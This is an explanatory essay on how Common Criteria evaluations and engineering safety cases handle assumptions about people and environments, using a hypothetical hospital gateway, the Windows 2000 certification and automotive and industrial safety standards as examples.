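| What the evaluators can check | Whether the manual tells administrators to choose strong passwords | Whether the gateway refuses 14 characters and accepts 15, and whether it locks the account on the fifth failure |

The developer has had to replace the vague word "strong" with two numbers, and the laboratory can now test whether the gateway enforces them. If a way of setting passwords bypasses the length check, the product is at fault and the developer has to correct it. Under the old version, an administrator with a four-letter password would have violated an assumption, but the gateway would still have met its security target.

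Password security still depends partly on people. "Hospitalgateway1" has sixteen characters but is a poor password, and even a good one gives little protection if the administrator also uses it on a website that criminals have broken into. The revised E5 covers these cases and traces directly to T3, so the developer no longer needs an assumption about passwords. The security target now has two assumptions instead of three, but it still has six environment objectives, so counting assumptions would overstate how much the hospital's burden has fallen.

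The lock also creates work for people. An attacker can enter five wrong passwords to shut the administrator out, and somebody then has to check that the request to unlock the account comes from her before unlocking it. If the developer leaves these steps to the hospital, it has to add another environment objective. A longer minimum password length may also lead more administrators to write their passwords down.

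Even so, the change is worthwhile. It removes a common mistake that the gateway can easily detect and leaves people with a narrower duty.

### Components from other companies

If the evaluated system is only part of a product, the rest of the product counts as environment, even if it is inside the same box. The security target must clearly describe the boundary, and the Common Criteria warn against presenting the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

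If a supplier doesn't provide the evidence evaluators need to examine its component, the standard places the component in the environment and requires an environment objective that it works as intended. Suppose the gateway uses another company's software library to check the signatures on updates, and that company won't show the laboratory the library's design. The developer would have to add an objective, "the signature library works as intended", to the row for T1. The justification for that row, previously the strongest in the table, would then depend on code the laboratory has not evaluated.

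The hospital can do little about this objective. It can train its administrator and appoint a deputy for the security officer, but it can't inspect a library inside a sealed product when the laboratory couldn't obtain the evidence either. The developer chose the supplier and is much better placed to test the library, replace it or negotiate for access. In this case, the division between system and environment depends on what evidence is available, which may have little to do with who can act.

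A component outside the evaluated system is part of the environment even if it has its own certificate. The certificate gives the customer better grounds for relying on the component, though the standard notes that the component's evaluation is unrelated to the system's. The hospital should check that the certified version and settings are the ones the gateway needs, and someone has to keep the component in that configuration.

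### Security targets without system objectives

An author can also write a *direct rationale* security target, which omits the system objectives and traces the functional requirements directly to the threats and policies. For T1, the developer would leave out O1 and argue that the functional requirements for checking signatures counter the threat. Protection profiles can take the same approach.

This saves a step, and the reader loses little where an objective would only have repeated a requirement in vaguer words. But the objectives are also supposed to be the part that a customer can understand. In a direct rationale security target, the hospital would find its own duties in ordinary language but would have to work out what the gateway is meant to do from the standardised requirements. This makes the division between system and environment harder for someone outside the field to see.

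The approach doesn't reduce what people have to do. The environment objectives remain because they are needed to uphold the assumptions, which no functional requirement can do.

### The fifth edition

These rules come from the 2022 edition. ISO (2026) lists a fifth edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC 15408-1:2026, as published in May 2026 and available for free. It replaces the 2022 international standard, which CCMB confirm had the same content as CC:2022.

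The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists four main changes: revised terminology, revised rules for claiming conformance to packages of requirements, a more accurate account of how add-on modules build on more than one base, and corrections. None of these is specifically about objectives or tracing, and clause 7.2 has the same eight headings as before. In an earlier draft of the new edition that ISO/IEC released for comment, the clause differed from the 2022 text only in cross-references and minor wording. The division and the tracing rules therefore very probably remain, although the revised terminology could have altered individual words.

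Users of the standard seem to have wanted corrections more than a new model. In March 2026, the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) told the responsible ISO working group that its members were struggling to apply CC:2022 alongside 263 pages of errata, and urged it to publish the revised editions as soon as possible. On the forum's website, fiona asked what had changed (*Documentation for ISO15408:2022*), and another member replied that an updated technical report, ISO/IEC TR 22216, would list all the changes and should appear soon.

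### Whether developers can leave too much to the customer

The tracing rules let a developer leave the whole defence against a threat to the environment, so the gateway's developer could replace O2, E1 and E2 in the row for T2 with a single environment objective: "The hospital ensures that nobody misuses an administrator's session." The tracing would be complete and the justification valid, since the threat can't occur if nobody misuses the session. The original version, with its log server and daily check, helps the hospital more but is harder to defend, because a reader can ask what happens when the officer is ill.

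Developers also have a financial reason to write environment objectives. For each system objective, they have to build a function, document it and have the laboratory evaluate it, and the product may fail the evaluation. For an environment objective, they only have to write a sentence in the security target and a passage in the manual.

A protection profile restricts this freedom, because a conforming product must have the functions that the profile requires. Evaluators may also object to a plainly unrealistic assumption. But the standard allows a developer to write a security target without a profile, and then the developer defines the problem and decides how to divide the solution.

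In the developer's defence, the hospital would have most of these duties anyway. With an unevaluated gateway, somebody would still have to close old accounts and look for suspicious new ones, but these duties might not be written down anywhere. The Common Criteria require the security target to state clearly what the environment must do, so that customers know enough to use the product properly. The tracing adds the reason for each duty. The security officer can see that his daily check is part of the defence against T2, estimate how many hours it will take, and tell the board before the purchase that he needs a deputy.

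This advantage depends on somebody at the hospital reading the security target. ISO/IEC advise purchasers to consider carefully whether an evaluated product suits their own situation and needs, but the person who signs the purchase order may see only the certificate, and the staff responsible for the duties may see neither document. The wording can also hide the duties. Many of the standard's examples begin with "the operational environment shall ensure", which nobody in a personnel department would take as an instruction to report a resignation the same day. EU law on AI also divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, but a security target by itself can't oblige the hospital to do anything.

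The hospital may also be unable to perform a duty it knows about. It can't verify the signature library, and if every gateway on the market follows the same profile, it may not find a product that requires less of its staff.

The main weakness is that clause 7.2 requires the developer to argue that the objectives are sufficient, but not to explain why a particular duty falls on the customer. E2 is easy to justify because the hospital has the list of authorised people and the gateway doesn't. If the clause had required an explanation for the original E5, the developer would have had to say why the gateway couldn't check the length of a password.

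## What evaluators check and what they take as true

An evaluator might object to A2 and the original E5, arguing that no hospital can ensure strong passwords. According to a note in Part 1 of the Common Criteria, assumptions count as true during an evaluation and are "not tested in any way". This seems to conflict with another statement in the same note, that evaluating a security target or a protection profile helps to detect assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product and its environment, and that these can become unacceptable.

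The two statements are compatible because an evaluator can reject the assumption that "users never make mistakes" without observing any users. But the note doesn't explain how unrealistic an assumption has to be before an evaluator rejects it, or at what point in the evaluation she would do so. The evaluators' instructions are in the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which divides an evaluation into small tasks called *work units*.

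### How evaluators read an assumption

The standard calls safeguards *sufficient* if they would counter the threats provided they work as claimed, and *correct* if they do work as claimed. Evaluators judge whether the whole solution is sufficient, but they judge correctness only for the product. For example, E2 is the security officer's daily comparison of new accounts with the list of authorised people. Evaluators check whether the comparison would expose an intruder's account, but they assume that the officer makes it.

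In one work unit, the evaluator determines whether the developer has explained each assumption in enough detail for customers to tell whether their own environment matches it. According to the methodology, customers who misunderstand an assumption may use the product where it isn't secure. A security target without assumptions passes this work unit automatically.

This work unit can make a vague assumption clearer. If the developer wrote only "administrators are suitable", the evaluator could send it back, because the hospital couldn't tell whether a contractor with six months' experience was suitable. But "administrators never make mistakes" would pass the test of clarity even though nobody could satisfy it, because any hospital can tell that its own environment doesn't match.

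Other work units cover the links between assumptions and environment objectives. If an assumption has no objective, the evaluator must give a fail verdict. She also checks whether the objectives are sufficient to uphold the assumption and whether each one contributes. If an objective merely restates the assumption, the developer still has to justify the link, but the justification can be as short as "Security Objective X directly upholds Assumption Y".

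In the gateway's security target, this makes the better-written objective harder to justify. The evaluator could question whether the practical test in E4 is sufficient to uphold A1, but E6 can be justified in one line because it only repeats A3 as a duty, which makes it sufficient by definition. A developer who wants an easy evaluation therefore has a reason to restate assumptions instead of proposing measures that a hospital could carry out.

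No work unit on the problem definition or the objectives requires evaluators to check whether an assumption is realistic. An experienced evaluator may well question an unrealistic assumption anyway, and could cite the note in Part 1 in support, but she would have to rely on her own judgement of how hospitals work.

### The test of whether guidance is reasonable

The methodology's explicit test of reasonableness applies to the product's manuals. The evaluators consider everyone whose mistakes could harm security, including the people who accept delivery of the product, install it, administer it and use it. For each role, the manual must describe the functions that need control, with warnings, as well as secure settings and the events that may require someone to act. One of the Common Criteria examples is removing a user's account when the user leaves the organisation, which K2 requires of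 the hospital's administrator.

The manual must also be clear and reasonable. It counts as unclear if an administrator or user could reasonably misread it and then use the product in a way that damages security. It counts as unreasonable if its requirements are inconsistent with the security target or "unduly onerous to maintain security".

This gives evaluators an indirect way to reject an assumption. The manual must cover the environment objectives, including those that uphold assumptions, and it fails if any measure it describes is unduly onerous. Deleting the measure would leave the manual incomplete, so the developer has to change the objective and perhaps the assumption behind it.

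Suppose the gateway writes 40,000 log entries a day, and the manual requires the security officer to read them all. At two seconds each, that would take more than 22 hours. An evaluator could call this unduly onerous without knowing anything about the hospital, and the developer would have to provide a filter that shows only new accounts, which might cut the task to ten minutes.

Most cases are less obvious. The methodology doesn't define "unduly" or set a limit in hours, so the laboratory has to imagine a typical customer. A task that is trivial for a bank with a night shift may be impossible for a clinic with one technician.

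A more serious limitation is that the test is about how burdensome an instruction is, not how likely people are to follow it. Following "Do not lend your account to a colleague" takes no time, but a surgeon may still lend hers when a colleague is locked out and a patient is waiting. The test is also of little use for assessing an assumption that administrators have no malicious intent, since being honest isn't burdensome.

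The evaluators also test part of the manual by installing the product and preparing its environment using only the developer's instructions. They treat any difficulty as a possible sign that the instructions are incomplete, unclear or unreasonable. This can reveal a missing step that the developer's own engineers would have filled in from memory. However, the person following the instructions is a security specialist who is paid to follow them carefully, so her success shows only that someone can install the gateway securely from the manual. Finding out how many ordinary operators would do so requires experiments with them.

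### Flaws that matter only if an assumption fails

Assumptions also affect how the evaluators attack the product. Before testing, they consider which environment objectives apply to the laboratory and make sure it meets them. In the methodology's example, an objective that the product has a single network connection would apply, but one about users' security clearances might not. If the gateway's security target requires a single connection, the evaluators will test it with one, so their results provide no evidence about a hospital where a department has plugged in its own router.

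The evaluators next search the documents for potential vulnerabilities. At one of the lower levels of analysis, they search under the headings of bypassing, tampering, direct attacks, monitoring and misuse. They can drop a vulnerability if measures in the environment, technical or otherwise, would prevent anyone from exploiting it, but they must record their reasons. For instance, if only authorised people can physically reach the product, the evaluators may decide not to test a way of tampering with its case.

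The same flaw can therefore lead to different verdicts. Suppose that typing an extremely long account name into the administration page stops the gateway from sending records to the log server, and that only someone in an administrator's session can do this.

- If the security target assumes that administrators are trustworthy and that nobody else can use their sessions, the evaluators can conclude that no attacker could exploit the flaw in the intended environment. The gateway can still receive its certificate.
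- If the security target lists misuse of an administrator's session as a threat, as T2 does, an intruder could use the flaw to hide a new account. The gateway fails if the attack is easy enough to fall within the level that the evaluation covers.

The code is identical in both cases. The laboratory does not test the assumption itself, and accepting it also removes the reason to test a part of the gateway that the laboratory could easily have examined.

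The evaluators' technical report must list the *residual* vulnerabilities they found, meaning those that an attacker can't exploit in the intended environment or could exploit only with greater resources than the evaluation covers. For each one, they give its source, the requirement it breaks, and the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker would need. The hospital could use this list to see what would go wrong if a particular assumption were false. But the methodology describes the report's account of penetration testing as being for other evaluators and evaluation authorities, and doesn't mention customers there.

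Evaluators have to return to flaws they dismissed in one situation, when a developer combines separately evaluated components into a larger product. They then check whether the premises for dismissing each component's vulnerabilities still hold. In one example, the original evaluators assumed that a service in an operating system was switched off. If the combined product switches it on, the flaws in that service count again. The same reasoning would apply when a hospital moves its administrator from a locked office to her home, but the hospital isn't carrying out an evaluation, so nobody is responsible for rechecking the dismissed flaws.

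### Checks for operator error since 1991

Evaluators were looking for dangerous mistakes by operators before the Common Criteria existed. The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC), published in London by the Department of Trade and Industry in 1991, set out criteria agreed by France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Under the "ease of use" criterion, evaluators checked whether someone could configure or use the product insecurely while reasonably believing it to be secure.

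If an administrator switches off packet filtering on a hospital gateway to diagnose a fault, and the gateway's status page still displays a green light, she may leave the filter off for months. Under ITSEC, the *sponsor*, the organisation that requested the evaluation, had to show that any error that disabled a security function would be easy to detect, and that people could detect an insecure configuration that looked secure. The evaluators then repeated the installation using only the manuals, and did further tests where necessary.

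ITSEC also required evaluators to check the sponsor's analysis for "undocumented or unreasonable assumptions about the intended environment". The same check applied to the analysis of known vulnerabilities. These passages don't define "unreasonable".

ITSEC evaluators usually had no more evidence about actual behaviour than today's evaluators do. The Department of Trade and Industry text explains that a sponsor can't generally provide evidence from actual use, so the evaluator must assume that people will follow the specified procedures. However, ITSEC covered complete systems in a known setting as well as products for general sale, and if a system was already in use, evaluators could assess its actual operating procedures. For example, a hospital that had its own installation evaluated could in principle have learned whether anyone was reading the logs.

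Version 2 of the Common Criteria had a family of requirements about misuse, labelled AVA_MSU. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2005) includes it from assurance level EAL3 upwards. At EAL4, the developer had to supply an analysis of how the guidance might lead to misuse, but the evaluators still had to do their own examination. They also tried out a sample of other procedures in the manual, as well as the installation procedures. They were supposed to choose procedures that were unclear, complex or frequently used, or in which an error would be especially serious.

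The 2022 methodology has no misuse family. The family probably disappeared in version 3.1, which came between the two editions. Several of the family's tests are now in the work units on guidance, and the definition of unreasonable guidance is the same word for word. The table compares the three documents.

| Check | 1991 | 2005, at EAL4 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable demands | Evaluators look for unreasonable assumptions about the environment | Evaluators look for unreasonable demands in the guidance | Same test as in 2005 |
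| Installation from the manuals alone | Evaluators repeat it | Evaluators perform it | Evaluators perform it |
| Other procedures in the manuals | Further tests where necessary | Evaluators try out a sample | No work unit for this among the guidance checks |
| Analysis of possible misuse | The sponsor supplies it | The developer supplies it | Not part of the guidance checks; evaluators consider misuse when they search for vulnerabilities |
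| Noticing an insecure state | The sponsor shows that people can detect it | Evaluators judge whether the guidance would let people detect it in time | An aim of the guidance checks, without a work unit of its own |

Dropping the developer's analysis may have saved paperwork without much loss, since the evaluators had to examine the guidance anyway. Losing the sample of everyday procedures seems worse. The hospital installs its gateway once, but its administrator closes accounts every week, and evaluators need to follow the instructions for closing an account to find out whether they make sense. They may still do this as part of their functional tests. On the other hand, the 2022 guidance checks come in a single version that includes the test of reasonableness, whereas in 2005 an evaluation at EAL1 or EAL2 had no misuse analysis.

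The 2005 methodology also had a password rule that treated human behaviour more realistically than most assumptions do. Developers had to calculate how hard it would be to guess a password, and evaluators had to check that any assumptions behind the calculation reflected the worst case. A calculation based on every possible combination of printable characters was not acceptable, because people tend to choose ordinary words, but it could be acceptable if the product itself filtered out such passwords. The worst-case requirement did not apply if the security target ruled that case out, so its author might have avoided the requirement by writing "administrators choose strong passwords" as an assumption.

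### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

In 2002, Microsoft's operating system Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4. The evaluation used a protection profile that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro criticised the certificate because of what this assumption left out. Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

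1. The result of an evaluation applies only where its assumptions are true.
2. This evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile.
3. Many computers with Windows 2000 were connected to the internet, where hostile people could reach them directly or trick a user into running a malicious program.
4. The number in "EAL4" indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product's claims. It doesn't extend those claims to an environment that the profile excludes.
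5. For the owners of the connected computers, the certificate was therefore little reason to believe that Windows 2000 was secure.

The first premise follows from K, S ⊢ R, and the fourth only restates what an assurance level measures. Since R can hold even when K is false, the argument shows only that owners needed other evidence that Windows 2000 was secure, not that it was insecure.

The third premise needs more care because it treats people on the internet as part of the "user community". A defender could say that the phrase refers to people with accounts, so a hospital with honest, well-supervised staff satisfied the assumption even if criminals were attacking its computers from abroad. This reading doesn't help the hospital much, because a malicious program can act with an honest administrator's rights, as in the attack through the laptop. Evaluators who assume that users are not hostile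 have little reason to examine what such a program can do.

In the 2005 edition of the Common Criteria, a product passes the vulnerability analysis at EAL4 if it resists an attacker with *low attack potential* in its intended environment. If only attackers with moderate or high potential could exploit a flaw, the evaluators list it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. The evaluators of Windows 2000 used an earlier edition of the methodology, so the details may differ. Even if the profile had assumed hostile users, an EAL4 certificate would not have been evidence that the product could resist a skilled and well-funded attacker.

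One reply to the criticism is that anyone could read the assumption in the profile. The phrase about non-hostile users is plain enough for a buyer to compare with its own situation, which is all that the 2022 work unit on assumptions requires. Microsoft didn't conceal the condition, and the evaluators had no duty to investigate whether customers met it. This is a good defence against a charge of deception, but a weaker defence of the certificate's usefulness, since many buyers never see the profile.

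The other reply is that buyers chose the profile through their procurement rules. If a government department will buy only operating systems evaluated against a certain profile, a vendor that wants the contract has to use that profile, however poorly it fits the department's networks. Much of the responsibility then belongs to whoever wrote the rules. But the fifth step of the argument doesn't depend on who was to blame, because a department that requires the wrong profile still lacks evidence about its own computers.

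The evaluators could hardly have prevented the mismatch. Under the note in Part 1, an assumption is unrealistic if it doesn't suit the type of product and its operational environment. The profile itself describes that environment, partly through its assumptions. A non-hostile user community may be a realistic assumption for an office network with vetted staff and no outside connection. An evaluator who checks the assumption against such a network will find nothing wrong, and no work unit on the assumptions or objectives requires her to find out where customers will actually install the product.

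In the 2005 edition, evaluators at EAL4 studied the product's design and part of its source code, normally repeated about 20% of the developer's tests, installed the product from its manuals and ran their own penetration tests. Windows 2000 had a comparable examination, so its certificate gave an organisation with a closed network independent grounds to believe that the security functions worked as described and that one employee's files were protected against a curious colleague.

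The certificate did not mean that an independent laboratory had found Windows 2000 secure for general use, or more secure than a competitor with a lower EAL, though a reader could easily take it that way. A competitor at EAL3 whose profile included hostile users would have had a less thorough examination of a more demanding claim. A hospital couldn't use the EALs alone to decide which of the two systems to put on its administrator's laptop.

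## Assumptions in safety cases and in components made for others

The hospital can collect evidence of whether its security officer reads his logs and use it in a safety case, though no laboratory will check this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Because the case concerns one setting, its author can name the people on whom the argument depends. Whether the author must also provide evidence about them depends partly on the method.

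Suppose the hospital decides that a daily check of new accounts is too slow, because an intruder could delete a patient's drug allergies from the records within minutes. It buys a gateway that keeps every new account closed for ten minutes and sends the officer on duty an alarm within the first minute, so that he can cancel a suspicious account before it opens. The safety case claims that no unauthorised person can use a new account, and this depends on the officer responding to every alarm within five minutes.

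### The five-minute claim in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it.

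Three other elements accompany the argument. A *context* element defines a term or refers to a document, such as the list of people who may have accounts. An *assumption*, drawn as an oval with the letter A, is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the five-minute claim could be one. A *justification*, drawn as an oval with the letter J, gives the author's reason for a claim or line of argument. For example, the case might cover only new accounts because another case covers existing ones.

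If the author attaches the five-minute assumption to the top claim, it applies to the whole argument below and doesn't need repeating. A justification applies only to the element beside it. The rule for assumptions keeps the diagram simple, but a large argument spans many pages, and an engineer who reviews only the page about the gateway's software could miss that its conclusions depend on an officer being awake.

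The SCSC standard warns authors against putting assumptions in context elements, but an assumption about people can enter one unnoticed. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) discusses a safety argument for an insulin pump that uses the pump's design documentation as context. The argument holds only if the pump in use still matches its design, and a patient may have altered it. Richard Hawkins and colleagues, who devised the example, gave two reasons for accepting this doubt. The first is that patients are generally considered responsible and there are no reports of tampering. The second is that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal any tampering. The second reason is much better, because patients who tamper may not report it, while the checks also work for irresponsible patients.

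An assumption in GSN has no supporting argument, so the simplest way for an author to present evidence about the officer is to turn the assumption into an ordinary claim and support it with records of past alarms. The author can also put a small black square on the link to the assumption, which refers readers to a separate argument for confidence in that link. A critic can attach counter-evidence, such as a record of an alarm that went unanswered for fourteen minutes. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross through the assumption.

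OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a related standard, uses different symbols for a claim the author assumes and a claim that still needs support. This lets a reviewer see whether the hospital has chosen to do without evidence about its officers or hasn't collected it yet.

### The same step in Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method in which every step of reasoning is deductive where possible, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. When a step needs an extra premise, whoever writes the case adds it as a *side claim*. Engineers sometimes call this an assumption, but it needs evidence like any other claim. *Assurance 2.0* has no separate oval for reasons, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes side claims as offering "additional justification or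 assumptions".

| Part of the step | In GSN | In Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | No unauthorised person can use a new account | The same |
| Supporting claims | The alarm arrives within one minute; the account stays closed for ten | The same |
| The officer responds within five minutes | An assumption beside the argument | A side claim, which the parent claim needs as much as it needs the supporting claims |
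| Evidence about the officer | Optional | Necessary, for example records of alarms and drills |

The step is not yet deductive, even though one minute for the alarm and five for the response make only six. The officer could respond after five minutes by opening the alarm on his phone, then spend another six trying to reach the administrator, and by then the account would be open. The author needs a further side claim, that the officer cancels an unauthorised account within three minutes of responding. The total is then nine minutes, with one to spare. This claim also requires him to recognise an unauthorised account, which takes judgement as well as speed.

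A careful author using GSN could find the same gaps, but the notation doesn't require anyone to close them. SCSC treat safety arguments as generally inductive, with premises that make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, and they caution reviewers against seeking an unattainable deductive argument. Bloomfield and Rushby reply in effect that a deductive step leaves doubts "nowhere to hide". Both have a point about claims that involve people, because making the step deductive doesn't make the officer any more reliable but does put all the doubt about him into side claims that a reviewer can question one at a time.

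The evidence for a side claim also has to distinguish between the claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure for this by the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the officers pass ten drills, all announced in advance and held in the afternoon. Officers who respond promptly day and night would probably pass (say 0.95), but so would officers who are slow only at night (say 0.85). The measure is 0.10 / 1.80, or about 0.06, so the drills are nearly worthless as evidence. If officers who are slow at night had only a 0.20 chance of passing unannounced drills at four in the morning, passing those drills would score about 0.65. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend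 putting numbers on such judgements, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. Even those ratings would show the hospital that it should have tested its officers at night.

### Doubts that the author has to answer

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as the alarm that went unanswered for fourteen minutes. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't justify the claim, such as the fact that all the drills took place in the afternoon. The hospital might answer the doubt about the drills by holding some at night. The unanswered alarm would probably force it to change something, perhaps by putting a second officer on call or by keeping each new account closed until an officer approves it.

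*Assurance 2.0* doesn't require certainty. A safety case's author must search for doubts and consciously decide what to do about each one, and may accept some as *residual doubts*. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above that one, without support. Until the author makes that decision, one unanswered question about the night shift would therefore leave the hospital's top claim unsupported, however thoroughly engineers had tested the gateway.

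This is a strong incentive to dismiss defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each dismissal and the assumptions behind it, including those about operating conditions. Suppose the hospital dismisses the doubt about nights because two officers are always on duty at night. If the hospital later cuts the night shift to one officer, whoever maintains the safety case can find the dismissal and reconsider it. This works only if the manager who sets the shifts tells that person about the change.

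### Comparison with a Common Criteria evaluation

In the gateway's security target, the five-minute response would be an assumption or an environment objective. Evaluators would take it as true, so records of fifty missed alarms at a hospital would not affect their verdict. A regulator reviewing the hospital's safety case can ask for those records and reject the case without them.

The difference is smaller if the author uses GSN and leaves the claim as an assumption, because the case then contains no more evidence about the officer than the security target does. GSN also lets the author assume something about the system itself, which the Common Criteria forbid. One example in SCSC's standard is the assumption that a system has no common-mode failures, meaning that no single cause makes several parts fail in the same way. A reviewer of a safety case therefore has to look for untested claims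 about the product as well as about people.

### Simplifications that are true enough

Safety cases contain some statements that their authors know are false. The calculation above assumes that the officer spends exactly five minutes on every alarm, although he might spend twenty seconds on one and four minutes on another. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call such a simplification a *felicitous falsehood*, an idea they take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A felicitous falsehood is a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand a system by leaving out details that would obscure what matters.

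A graph of real response times would be more accurate, but the single figure of five minutes makes it easier to see that the argument has one minute to spare. The figure is accurate enough for this decision as long as no response takes more than six minutes. In *Assurance 2.0*, the author can state this limit as a side claim and provide evidence for it. If the hospital later shortened the delay for new accounts from ten minutes to eight, officers with the same response times would be too slow.

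The calculation also treats each alarm as if it were the only one. That is reasonable for an administrator's occasional mistake, but an intruder can create two accounts at once. If the officer works as slowly as the side claims allow, he or she responds six minutes after the accounts are created, cancels the first at nine minutes and cancels the second at twelve, two minutes after it has opened. The simplification is therefore not accurate enough to support the safety case's main claim, which covers intruders.

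Barrett and colleagues distinguish felicitous falsehoods from useful assumptions, which people accept so that they can get on with an analysis, whether or not they are true. "An officer is on duty at every hour" is a useful assumption. If it is false on Sunday nights, the argument fails on those nights, and nobody has gained any insight from assuming otherwise. A reviewer can tell the two apart by substituting the truth and checking whether the decision changes. The hospital's decision stays the same if it replaces "exactly five minutes" with the actual range of times, but it has to find another officer if it replaces "at every hour" with "except on Sunday nights".

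An author could defend an unrealistic assumption by calling it an idealisation. Barrett and colleagues expect the person who approves a system to be able to spot felicitous falsehoods that are "doing too much work". In their trial, a team played the domain experts and decision-makers of a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team reworked the safety argument partly to make such simplifications easier to find, but had little real evidence to test them against.

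### Components whose makers don't know the user

The hospital could collect evidence about its own officers, but the gateway's maker couldn't, because it designed the gateway before it had any customers. Makers of safety components are usually in this position. They rely on *assumptions of use*, conditions that they place on whoever builds the component into a larger system. Three safety standards have their own versions:

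- Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, the supplier provides a *safety manual*. It describes what the component does, how it can fail, what maintenance it needs, and the constraints and assumptions behind these statements.
- ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers the *safety element out of context*, which a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require. The carmaker later checks those assumptions, and if one is wrong, someone has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the mismatch is harmless.
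- Under EN 50129, the standard for railway signalling, a product's safety case lists *safety-related application conditions*. Anyone who relies on that case in a larger one must either fulfil each condition or carry it forward into the new list.

The railway rule is effective at keeping conditions documented. However, a condition that neither the maker nor the builder of the signalling system can fulfil passes to the railway company, which can pass it on only to its own staff.

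Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar chain of safety cases. A supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about the intended use of a machine, and an operating company about its actual use. Another component can fulfil some of the supplier's assumptions, for instance by providing a reliable signal. Others restrict how people may use the machine. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if the heat is detectable through their clothes. The manufacturer may therefore have to restrict what workers wear. (A buyer doesn't always get a component safety case to build on, and Barrett and colleagues report that frontier AI developers don't currently provide them.)

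Suppose the camera's maker states in its safety manual that a worker's outer clothing must be at least 3°C warmer than the surroundings. A manufacturer fits the camera to driverless forklifts. The manufacturer cannot measure the temperature of workers' clothing, so it writes in the forklift manual that nobody near the vehicles may wear heavily insulated clothes. A frozen-food company then buys ten forklifts for a warehouse at −20°C.

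The maker may fail to state an assumption because it never noticed it. If the engineers tested the camera only on colleagues in shirts, they may not have realised that clothing mattered, and the safety manual would not mention it. Adler and Klaes argue that a safety case helps because it explains how the assumptions were derived, so an auditor can look for missing ones.

The condition can also get lost when the manufacturer's engineer copies "detects workers within eight metres" from the data sheet without it. In GSN, an argument that one company shares with another should include the assumptions and context attached to each shared claim, but a data sheet doesn't have to follow GSN.

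Something different is lost in the forklift manual, which replaces "3°C warmer" with "heavily insulated". The warehouse manager could have checked the temperature difference with an infrared thermometer, but he can't tell whether a padded jacket counts as heavily insulated. Since the manual doesn't mention the camera, he may also think the rule is meant to keep sleeves from getting caught.

Even if he understands it, another department orders the jackets, and agency workers bring their own. In any case, nobody can work for long at −20°C without insulated clothes. The assumption was sensible for a car factory but unrealistic in this warehouse. The first company able to discover this can't change the camera. The food company could best have protected itself by reading the forklift manual before it signed the contract.

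### Drivers as a percentage

Assumptions about people are usually not expressed in numbers, but ISO 26262 contains an exception. Under this standard, engineers consider what could happen if a function of the car failed. They estimate how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and whether the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. The last of these is called *controllability*, and an annex gives percentages as guidance for the controllability classes.

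The three estimates determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The table shows the level for failures that could kill someone, in a common situation (more than 10% of driving time) and in a rare one (less than 1%).

| Controllability class | People who can avoid the harm | Common situation | Rare situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | No ASIL | No ASIL |
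| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B | No ASIL |
| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C | ASIL A |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D | ASIL B |

A steering assistant might wrongly turn the wheel at motorway speed. If its engineers estimate that 92% of drivers could keep the car in its lane, the failure is in class C2 and the function needs ASIL C. If they later find that only 88% could, the failure moves to C3 and the function needs ASIL D. The limit on dangerous random hardware failures then falls from one per ten million hours to one per hundred million, and the design and testing requirements become stricter. A revision from 98% to 91% would not have changed the requirements, because both figures are in C2.

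If 1,000 drivers experienced the failure, up to 10 could come to harm in C1, up to 100 in C2, and more than 100 in C3. With each step, the standard requires a more reliable car to make up for drivers' less reliable responses. By contrast, an assumption that "administrators choose strong passwords" allows for no exceptions, so the developer never has to decide how much stronger the product should be if one administrator in ten chooses a weak one.

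The percentages still depend on assumptions about drivers. Under ISO 26262, engineers must assume that drivers are fit to drive, hold a licence and obey the law. The "at least 99%" estimate therefore excludes exhausted drivers, although some cars now monitor the driver's attention. Carmakers also have a financial reason to be optimistic, since a lower ASIL is cheaper to achieve. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the analysis, but the reviewer may have no better data on drivers than the engineers had.

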